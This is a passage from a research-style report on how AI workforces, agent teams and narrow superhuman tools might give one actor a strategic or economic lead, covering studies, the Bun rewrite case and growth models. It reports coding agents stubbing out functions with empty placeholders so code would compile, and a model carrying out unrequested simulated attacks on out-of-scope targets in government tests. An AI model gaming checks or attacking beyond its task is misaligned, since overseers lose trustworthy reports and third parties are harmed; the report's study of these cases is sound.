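The two rules give very different results for very large workforces. With a fixed λ, enough researchers could make research go arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions one way to model this, in which a growing workforce takes the easily divided tasks first and each further task is harder to divide. In effect, λ falls as the workforce grows.

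Trammell proposes adding a separate limit. The useful research input at any time is the number of researchers or the number that existing methods can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. He calls those methods "parallelization technology". Examples would include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once.

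Trammell sees two obstacles to doing AI research in parallel. First, some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips shorten each experiment. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Because AIs can share code and context easily, he expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. After that, raising the limit further would require better methods, and how quickly they raised it would affect any feedback from automated AI research.

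This argument is theoretical, and Trammell says that hardly anyone has measured the limit. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. If so, we can learn little from history about where the limit lies for a workforce thousands of times larger. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time.

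Even if the researchers cooperated perfectly, a shortage of other inputs could cap their progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which research needs both workers and computing power, and a parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one can substitute for the other. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers with a fixed stock of chips would speed up AI software progress by a factor of about 30. This is close to the 2⁵, or 32, that the formula gives when workers and chips have equal weight. The result depends heavily on ρ. With the same weights, the cap would be about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1 and only 4 at ρ = −0.5, so the figure of 30 isn't reliable until someone can estimate ρ more precisely.

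### Tests of agent teams

Experiments with small teams of agents show some of these limits. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task until they agreed. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The researchers ran nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Teams had up to four agents, with the same tools and the same limit on total steps as the single agents.

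| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns show the change relative to the single agent. Across all tasks and all kinds of team, the average change was almost zero (−0.3 per cent).

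The records of individual runs explain the extremes. To analyse a company, one agent could read news about it, another could read its official filings and a third could study its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team then spent its effort on messages about a job that needed only one agent.

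Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. As models improve, single agents will exceed that rate on more tasks. Because of coordination, teams also used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance.

Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17 times, compared with about four times under a coordinator. Amplification here means the extra computation caused by failures of coordination, but the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The researchers' statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

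In one respect, the study's design understates what replication could do. It compares one agent with four on the same fixed budget, but an owner with spare chips would add budget with each agent. If the work can be divided, four agents that waste half their effort still do twice as much as one. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also date from 2025.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a test in which larger teams of agents built web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The number of tokens each agent used fell as teams grew to about eight, because the agents were dividing the work, then rose again in larger teams. Total token use kept rising. Token use is a measure of cost, so the result shows that these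 teams became inefficient beyond about eight agents, which is far short of a million. Teams may still be useful well beyond the point where they become inefficient, since an owner in a hurry might accept the extra cost.

### Agents in real software projects

Larger groups of AI agents have already done serious work on tasks that suited them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner had an interest in the outcome because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

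He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, which wrote them up as a guide for the other copies. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows ran over 11 days, with a peak of around 64 agents at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others checked it for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections.

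The agents shared a goal but still interfered with each other's work. Within minutes, one set aside unfinished changes in the shared code, another restored them, and another command discarded uncommitted work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate working copies of the code. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, and he had to change their instructions again.

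The finished version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Sumner says that Anthropic's Claude Code now runs on the Rust version. Willison (2026), a software developer, found a version number in the copy on his own computer that supports this. Sumner puts the cost at $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

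If engineers earn $50 to $100 an hour, a year's work by three of them costs $300,000 to $600,000. The agents were therefore two to four times cheaper, not counting Sumner's time, but more than 30 times faster. The speed probably came from having so many agents ready to start at once, rather than from each agent working faster than a person. Sixty-four agents running nonstop for 11 days would supply about 17,000 agent-hours, compared with roughly 6,000 hours for the three engineers. The real total was presumably lower, since 64 was the peak, but an agent-hour may well have been worth less than an engineer's hour. A company couldn't have matched this speed by hiring a hundred engineers for 11 days, because they would have spent most of that time learning the code.

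Translating an existing program was close to an ideal job for copies. The work divided into files and needed few new design decisions, and the tests made the results easy to check. But 19 known faults got past both the tests and the reviewing agents before the team fixed them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Shared blind spots among the copies would produce this kind of clustering, although human translators might have made the same mistakes.

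AI has brought a much smaller gain at a company where people still direct and check the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company and their 196,212 pull requests, which are batches of code changes that colleagues review before accepting them, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

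Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company approached its target only in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. Under Amdahl's law, output would double if half of the original work took no time and the other half took as long as before. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. With the strictest controls for changes over time, the gain was about 1.5 times.

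Much of the remaining work was review. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and within months automated reviews covered more of the code than human reviews did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter human checking hadn't visibly harmed quality. But if an owner removes this bottleneck by having copies check each other's work, the copies will miss mistakes that fall in any blind spots they share.

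The gains were largest in codebases the company had started since 2022 and barely present in its older ones.

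## What does a general system gain from narrow superhuman tools?

Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so a tool that works on different principles can sometimes supply what additional copies would not. A proof checker rejects a faulty argument however convincing it sounds, and a chess program finds moves that no grandmaster would consider. The coupling route relies on such tools to raise a system of ordinary professional ability above rivals who lack them.

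Suppose a general system has to find a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme. It first reduces the job to a prediction that a tool can make, such as which of a million known compounds should bind to one site on the enzyme. It sends the enzyme's structure and the list of compounds to a program that predicts binding, and the program returns a score for each compound. The general system then has to decide whether to trust the scores, perhaps by checking that compounds already known to work rank near the top. Finally, it orders the best candidates and books laboratory time.

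Only the scoring needs superhuman ability, but a mistake in any other step can make the tool's output useless, as when the tool ranks compounds perfectly but for the wrong enzyme.

The judgement required also depends on the kind of tool.

| Kind of tool | What it needs | What it returns | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine over possible moves, such as a chess program | Exact rules and a way to score outcomes | A strong plan | The rules leave out part of the real situation |
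| Predictor of a physical system, such as a program that predicts protein shapes | Many good measurements | An estimate of what would happen | The new case is unlike the measured ones |
| Automatic checker, such as a proof checker or a test suite | A precise standard of success | A verdict or a score | The standard misses what people actually wanted |

Checkers are the least sophisticated of these tools, and perhaps the most useful to a language model. A model can generate thousands of guesses with little compute, and a checker makes them worthwhile by identifying any that are correct.

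### What combinations have achieved

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that coupled a language model to a planner. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and promises are not binding. The planner used the board and the conversations to predict each player's moves, then searched for a good reply. It passed the intended moves to the language model, which wrote messages to fit them. Other programs discarded messages that made no sense or contradicted the plan.

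Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scoring more than twice the human average and ranking in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. The league didn't test the language model without its planner, so we don't know how much of the score came from combining them. Cicero played at the level of a very good human, well short of superhuman. Still, the planner couldn't have negotiated alone, and the language model had no search of its own for choosing which alliance to seek.

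AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, combines language models with an evaluator. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better programs, and the evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the population. The ranking also preserves some variety, for example in length and complexity, so the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

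The method suits any problem whose solutions a computer can score. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling in data centres, faster matrix multiplication and circuit design among its uses. Novikov and colleagues, who introduced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about three quarters of them and improved on it on about a fifth. When they removed the evolutionary search and had the model keep revising the same starting program, results on two test problems were clearly worse.

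AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The same saving on hardware the size of OpenAI's in 2025 would be equivalent to about 8,000 H100 chips. That is worth a great deal of money for one piece of code, but a rival could make up the difference by buying slightly more hardware. Rivals can also build similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

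Google's AI co-mathematician offers the clearest comparison of a system with and without the added machinery. Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by one of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, reports that Epoch flew thirty people to Berkeley in May 2025 to invent problems that a professional might work on or give to an advanced collaborator. Epoch had not originally planned this tier, but added it when AI systems' scores on FrontierMath rose from 2 per cent at launch to between 10 and 25 per cent within months.

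*AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that its system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48 per cent), compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system's underlying model. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, so the developers never saw them. The system solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but missed two that others had solved.

This is impressive, but only partly a result about tools. *AI co-mathematician* credits the improvement to parallel lines of investigation, compulsory rounds of review and added tools, and it isn't possible to tell from the overall score how much each contributed. Parallel investigation and review are closer to the replication route. The score may also be slightly off, because a month later Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all its problems. QbitAI's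 *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 by September 2026. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but a company whose lead depended on the co-mathematician's workflow and tools would have lost it in about four months to a competitor with a better model.

Ordinary supporting software can help a general system as much as any specialist tool. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. Such a test needs a harness, the software that shows the model its surroundings and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features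 control which parts of a long history the model can still see. They are not superhuman, but they removed nearly all of the model's failures.

Comparing a bare model with one that has tools can therefore exaggerate what the tools contribute, since better notes alone might have closed much of the gap. Testing a bare model can also badly understate what its owner could do with it. Developers know their own models best, so they may be better placed than their customers to build this software.

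### Many services or one agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case that a collection of specialised systems, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, could match a general agent. Companies and governments want AI to do particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every skill. They do need a general ability to produce new services as demands arise, but that is research and development, which AI can automate one task at a time. Drexler concludes that this process could eventually deliver superintelligent-level services of every kind without anyone building a single superintelligent agent.

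He supports this by pointing to how people already organise difficult work. A company that makes chemicals needs organic chemists, accountants, engineers and sales staff. They can train in parallel because their subjects overlap little, and whoever coordinates them needs to know only a little of each subject. A translation system from 2017 divided its work in a similar way. A managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without being assigned them.

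With thousands of services available, a coordinator needs a way to find the right one. Drexler suggests describing each task and each service by a long list of numbers, or vector, so that similar ones lie close together. For a task vector q and a service vector k, a common measure of closeness is

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

where q · k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |q| and |k| are the lengths of the vectors. A value near 1 means a close match, and a value near 0 means that the two have little in common. The coordinator picks the service with the highest value. If nothing scores well, the task falls in a gap, and someone has to develop a new service to fill it.

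The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such arrangements won't last if people remain in them. The essay responds to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which would calculate and advise while people decided and acted. The standard example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and leaves the driving to the driver. Branwen's economic objection also uses Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed, so the system will lose to a competitor that removes the person.

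This has already been tested in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

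That history is a warning for the coupling route, because the general intelligence gradually became a hindrance to the superhuman tool it worked with. But a chess program covers the whole of chess, while a program that predicts binding covers only one step in developing a drug. Someone or something still has to choose the disease, run the laboratory and persuade a regulator. A general partner probably stays useful as long as much of the job lies outside the tool's field.

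Branwen also argues that agents will think better than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a question, whereas a pure tool works only with what it is given. An agent can also behave as a tool whenever action wouldn't help, so with enough training it should never do worse. *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering planning. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the tool itself, and the best plan may be to put it in charge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them.

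Drexler would accept some of this, since the AI services he describes include agents with limited tasks, but he disagrees about who makes the important decisions. He argues that speed is often critical in carrying out a tactic but quality matters more in choosing a strategy, so leaders could take time to pick among excellent options without falling behind. This seems right for a government that spends a month deciding on a treaty, but wrong for anyone defending a computer network. It also assumes that the leaders choose well, but in advanced chess, people eventually made the choices worse as well as slower.

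These objections cast doubt on getting the benefits of the coupling route while people approve every step. They don't apply to the route itself, because its general system is already an agent. Some researchers still want people to approve every step, for safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. People could use it to speed up research or to check the actions that riskier agents propose.

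In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these, including systems that combine several tools under human oversight. Without that oversight, a human-level agent connected to narrow superhuman tools could have all three, even if the agent and each tool pass his test separately. The agent would supply the autonomy and generality, and the tools would supply superhuman ability in their fields. A regulator who examined only individual models would probably miss this.

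### A patchwork that nobody owns

Such a combination could also appear without anyone planning it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility "patchwork AGI", in which many agents, each below human level overall, reach general ability together by passing work to one another. In the paper's example, one agent splits a financial analysis among three specialists and combines the results. This example is favourable, because Kim and colleagues' agent teams gained by far the most on this kind of task.

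The economic argument for a patchwork is that the best general model costs too much for most jobs, so customers will turn to cheaper specialized models. Whether these models join into a network depends on how easily they can find and use each other. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make this easier. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains hard, but its abilities could grow suddenly if connecting them becomes very easy or someone introduces a much better coordinating program. People might remain part of the network, for example by doing physical tasks on its instructions.

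Tomašev and colleagues are mainly worried about safety, but their idea also matters for strategic advantage. A network that anyone can hire gives nobody a lead, just as companies gain no lead over each other by using the same suppliers. An advantage would go to whoever controlled the coordinating program or could shut others out. Getting a lead from coupling therefore requires at least one part that rivals can't hire, such as an unusually good predictor or the private data behind it.

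### Which fields carry strategic weight

A program that plays perfect chess gives its owner no power over anyone. Drexler repeats Bostrom's list of abilities that might give such power: improving intelligence, economic production, developing technology, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. He warns against confusing "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, with "superpowers". In Bostrom's sense, an actor has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world, so two actors can't have the same superpower at once.

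Hacking is the field on that list where AI companies and governments have published the most worrying results. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. In February, it had treated a launch as "High", the level below, for the first time, and only as a precaution. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

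The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra in simulated networks, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These results show ability in simulations, but not against a real organisation whose staff notice and respond. A model that behaves this way would also be a poor policy tool for a state that wants to coerce one rival, because it might attack third parties.

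The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading someone to give to charity is much easier than persuading a general to change sides. But politics also depends partly on changing many people's views slightly, and an AI system can hold a very large number of conversations at once.

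Astra is a general model that became very good at hacking, rather than a separate hacking tool that a general model learned to use. Superhuman ability in an important field could therefore arise inside a general system, as in Sotala's "crucial capabilities". The owner then wouldn't need to connect the system to a separate tool for that field. Tools may help defenders more than attackers, because a checker can verify that a program lacks a whole class of flaws. Drexler notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of certain security guarantees.

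*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a LessWrong post by benwr, argues that the ability to take strategic action in the real world matters more than other abilities. It calls an AI agent "strategically superhuman" if the agent is better at this than the best groups of people. The skills it lists include predicting people and groups, persuading and delegating, and making robust plans over years. Such an agent could be worse than people at almost everything else. It could pay a person to solve a Rubik's cube, for example, and could presumably pay for or operate a narrow superhuman tool in the same way.

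The definition includes having the means to act. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that an agent on a laptop with no money would hardly defeat humanity. The author agreed that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, however well it reasons, until it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. Another reader pointed out that people would have strong AI tools too, which would make them harder for an agent to beat. The author accepted this in principle but expected agents to be able to use most of the same tools.

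If the argument in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* is right, a general system's judgement limits what it can gain from narrow superhuman tools. A system with professional-level judgement would choose how to use them no better than a professional would. This limit matters less for a state, which already has leaders, money and a strategy, than for a small group starting from nothing.

### Where the gains stop

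Physical trials are the most obvious limit. Suppose 100 of the million compounds would block the enzyme, and the predictor identifies 90 of them but also wrongly passes 1 per cent of the rest. It would pass about 10,000 compounds, fewer than one in a hundred of which would work. By testing only those compounds, a laboratory would still need just 110 or so tests to find one that works, compared with about 10,000 if it tested at random. At 100 tests a week, the wait for the first success would fall from almost two years to just over a week.

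Trials in patients take as long as before, though. If they last eight years, the project shrinks from ten years to eight, however good the predictor becomes. An owner could run many such projects in parallel and finish with far more drugs, but the first would arrive only two years sooner.

Predictors also need data, which some of the most important fields lack. Biologists have spent decades measuring the shapes of proteins, and weather services record the atmosphere every day, but nobody has data on thousands of comparable wars, coups or financial crises. Cicero could plan because the game Diplomacy has fixed rules, a small board and a clear winner, whereas a real negotiator often doesn't know what the other side can do, or even what it wants.

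A general system may also be unable to tell when its tool is wrong. Go programs play far better than any person, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that played poorly in general but beat one of the best programs by leading it into positions it misjudged. Human players then learned the method and won with it too. A user who relied on the program for advice would not have noticed the error until the game was lost, and an enemy who found a similar flaw in a planning tool would have good reason to keep it secret.

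A general system can catch a narrow tool's errors when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A general system of ordinary ability can safely use a superhuman mathematics tool if a proof checker verifies the proofs. It can also use a superhuman chemistry tool, although each check requires a laboratory test. It would have much more trouble with a superhuman strategy tool, because bad advice might take ten years to prove wrong.

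Framing the problem is also harder than it looks. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. They had to supply a written problem statement, a simple starting program and a way to judge results. They spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions, because they discovered much of what they wanted only after seeing it go wrong. These experts did the work that the coupling route assigns to the general system. An AI agent that could do this work reliably would be a bigger advance than another good tool.

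A system that combined enough narrow tools would no longer be narrow. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means effectively the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and his full model includes a service that presents all the others through one seamless interface. To someone using it, that would be a superhuman general intelligence, whatever its internal structure. As a sign of this change, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields, though they accept that the change may be too gradual to pin to a date.

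An agent with a dozen superhuman tools clearly does not yet have superhuman general intelligence. It would come close if it could build a new superhuman tool whenever a task required one. Human engineers already build such tools, so an AI system of ordinary professional ability might learn to do so too. But each new tool would need plentiful data or a reliable way to score results. The agent and its tools would therefore probably become superhuman in mathematics, software and parts of chemistry long before they could outdo experienced people at running a country or holding an alliance together.

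## Could an AI workforce let one country or company outgrow its rivals?

A country whose economy grew to nine times the size of everyone else's combined could dictate terms without threatening anybody. One economy rarely outgrows the others by that much, partly because growth depends on labour and no country can quickly add many workers. An AI workforce would change this if a country could buy AI workers the way it buys machines.

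### Buying labour with capital

Economists often describe an economy with a production function such as

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is a year's output, L is the number of workers, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings and so on) and A stands for technology. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 23 per cent, because the same people now have to operate twice as many machines. Saving and investing therefore can't keep an economy growing quickly for long. Doubling both capital and workers doubles output. If AI workers count as labour, a country can use its savings to buy both, then use the extra output to buy more of both, and growth no longer runs down.

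Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask how cheap an AI worker would have to be for this to produce growth of 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate. Leaving aside wear and new technology, their condition amounts to

growth rate = 0.30 × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

where s is the share of output that the country saves and c is the price in dollars of an AI worker as productive as the average American one. A country that saves 20 per cent of its output would grow at 30 per cent a year if an AI worker cost $15,000, but at only 6 per cent if one cost $150,000.

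Erdil and Besiroglu derive the $15,000 figure from an estimate of the brain's computation and the price of chips in 2023. It looks too low, because it is roughly the cost of one year's computing, while the formula requires the cost of adding a worker permanently. In their own example, a chip and three years of electricity cost $60,000, and the chip could run about 1.6 brain-equivalents. That comes to $37,500 per worker and growth of about 16 per cent. But they report that hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, so falling prices would make up the difference in three or four years. The estimate leaves out robots, which would add to the price.

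AI workers could also do research, which raises the level of technology. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that doubling research effort in the United States eventually raises that level by about 25 per cent. At that rate, growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling all the workers and capital raised output by more than about 60 per cent. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

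Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to full automation. They divide all work into tasks, rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each, and assume that machines can do increasingly demanding tasks over time. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year, much as it has in rich countries. If machines take over all tasks, whether in five years or 20, growth settles at 18 per cent a year.

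That 18 per cent follows almost directly from the assumption that, once machines do all the work in this model, a dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output a year. The growth rate is (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2, where 0.10 is wear, 0.04 is people's impatience and the 2 reflects their wish to spend some of the gain early. If a dollar of capital yielded 30 cents, growth would be 8 per cent.

In *GATE*, AI progress depends on investment. Spending on chips and research automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more spending. The results assume a planner who invests in the best interests of consumers everywhere. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, such a planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast review, singles out the default scenario's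 23 per cent growth in world output in 2027. Nobody has invested on the planner's scale, so that figure is not a forecast of what real investors will achieve. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* also acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace all human labour, although in practice it would probably need robots.

### Tasks that hold the rest back

A restaurant with unlimited free cooks still can't serve more diners than its waiters can manage. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this thought to whole economies and call the limiting tasks "weak links". Suppose output depends on two groups of tasks, X and Z, combined as a weighted harmonic mean:

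Y = 1 / (0.8/X + 0.2/Z)

All quantities start at 1. If AI raises X tenfold, output rises to about 3.6. If AI makes X unlimited, output rises only to 5 and stays there until Z expands.

Jones and Tonetti's general formula for the gain from unlimited automation is

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the automated tasks' share of costs and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The harmonic mean is the case where σ is 0.5. The table applies the formula to that example and to two that Jones and Tonetti discuss.

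| Tasks automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, a third of the economy | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| Tasks making up 80% of costs | × 2 | × 5 | × 125 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite 0.45 to 0.87 for a related quantity, the ease of replacing labour with capital. The argument is sensitive to a number that economists know only roughly.

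The two pairs of economists also treat displaced workers differently, and this matters as much as σ. The fivefold limit assumes that Z stays fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that everyone displaced by AI moves to the remaining tasks, so in the example five times as many people would work on Z and output would rise 25-fold. The actual increase is probably between the two and would change over time, because an accountant, for example, needs time to retrain as an electrician.

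The second row applies to an AI workforce confined to office work. With σ at 0.5, the country that owned it would be 50 per cent richer. If the displaced office workers doubled the number of people doing manual work, and office and manual workers had previously earned the same in total, the country would be twice as rich. Either gain would be extraordinary by historical standards, but a country that started with a quarter of world output would end up with only 33 or 40 per cent of it, even if no other country grew richer.

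In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches just 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If people always kept 5 per cent of tasks, unlimited automation of the rest would multiply output by about 3.6 with σ at 0.3, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve.

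The historical half of Jones and Tonetti's work relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks industry had automated and when, an approach they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have outpaced workers by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across American business, but report that the gap could be as low as 0.1 points if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to a talk by Jones, accepts much of his framework but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than he does. They seem to disagree mainly about dates. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that the last tasks to be automated are worth the most, so steady automation would bring slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also expects the large gains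 to wait until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. He adds that the dangers may come sooner, because damaging a single weak link can be very costly. An actor with human-level AI might therefore be able to hurt a rival's economy well before it could outgrow it.

Forecasts for the next decade are far lower than any of these. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel (2024), questioning some of Acemoglu's choices, estimate 0.7. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points from the OECD, 0.29 from economists at the European Central Bank, and 30 from Epoch AI. If one country alone received Aghion and Bunel's gain for ten years, its share of world output would rise from 25 per cent to a little over 26. The low estimates concern AI that helps with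 some tasks in the near future. They are of little use for predicting the effects of AI that could replace most workers, but they are a fair guide to what happens if such AI doesn't arrive.

### How long it takes to pull away

A country with 25 per cent of world output is a third the size of all the others together. To reach 90 per cent it has to be nine times their size, so it must grow 27-fold relative to them. If it grows at rate g and they grow at rate h, this takes

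years = ln 27 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

The table assumes the others grow at 3 per cent a year. Its last column shows where the leader's share would level off if the others matched its growth rate after three years.

| Leader's yearly growth | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 90% | Share if others match it after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 171 | 26% |
| 10% | 17 | 50 | 29% |
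| 20% | 7 | 22 | 35% |
| 30% | 5 | 14 | 40% |
| 100% | 1.7 | 5 | 71% |

Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent annual growth would have to continue for more than two decades, without any rival copying it, to produce economic dominance. Dominance within a few years would require an economy that doubles about every year. No office workforce could achieve that alone, because people or machines would also have to build the factories.

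Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author describes as speculative and tentative, reaches dominance another way. If AI automates physical as well as cognitive work, output can buy labour, which makes more output, so a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one. The illustrative formula is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Take two countries, one twice the size of the other. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only about 1.8 times, and the gap between them has widened from 2 to 1 to 11 to 1. The leader needs no better technology or policy than its rival, only a head start in size.

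### Trade, imports and imitation

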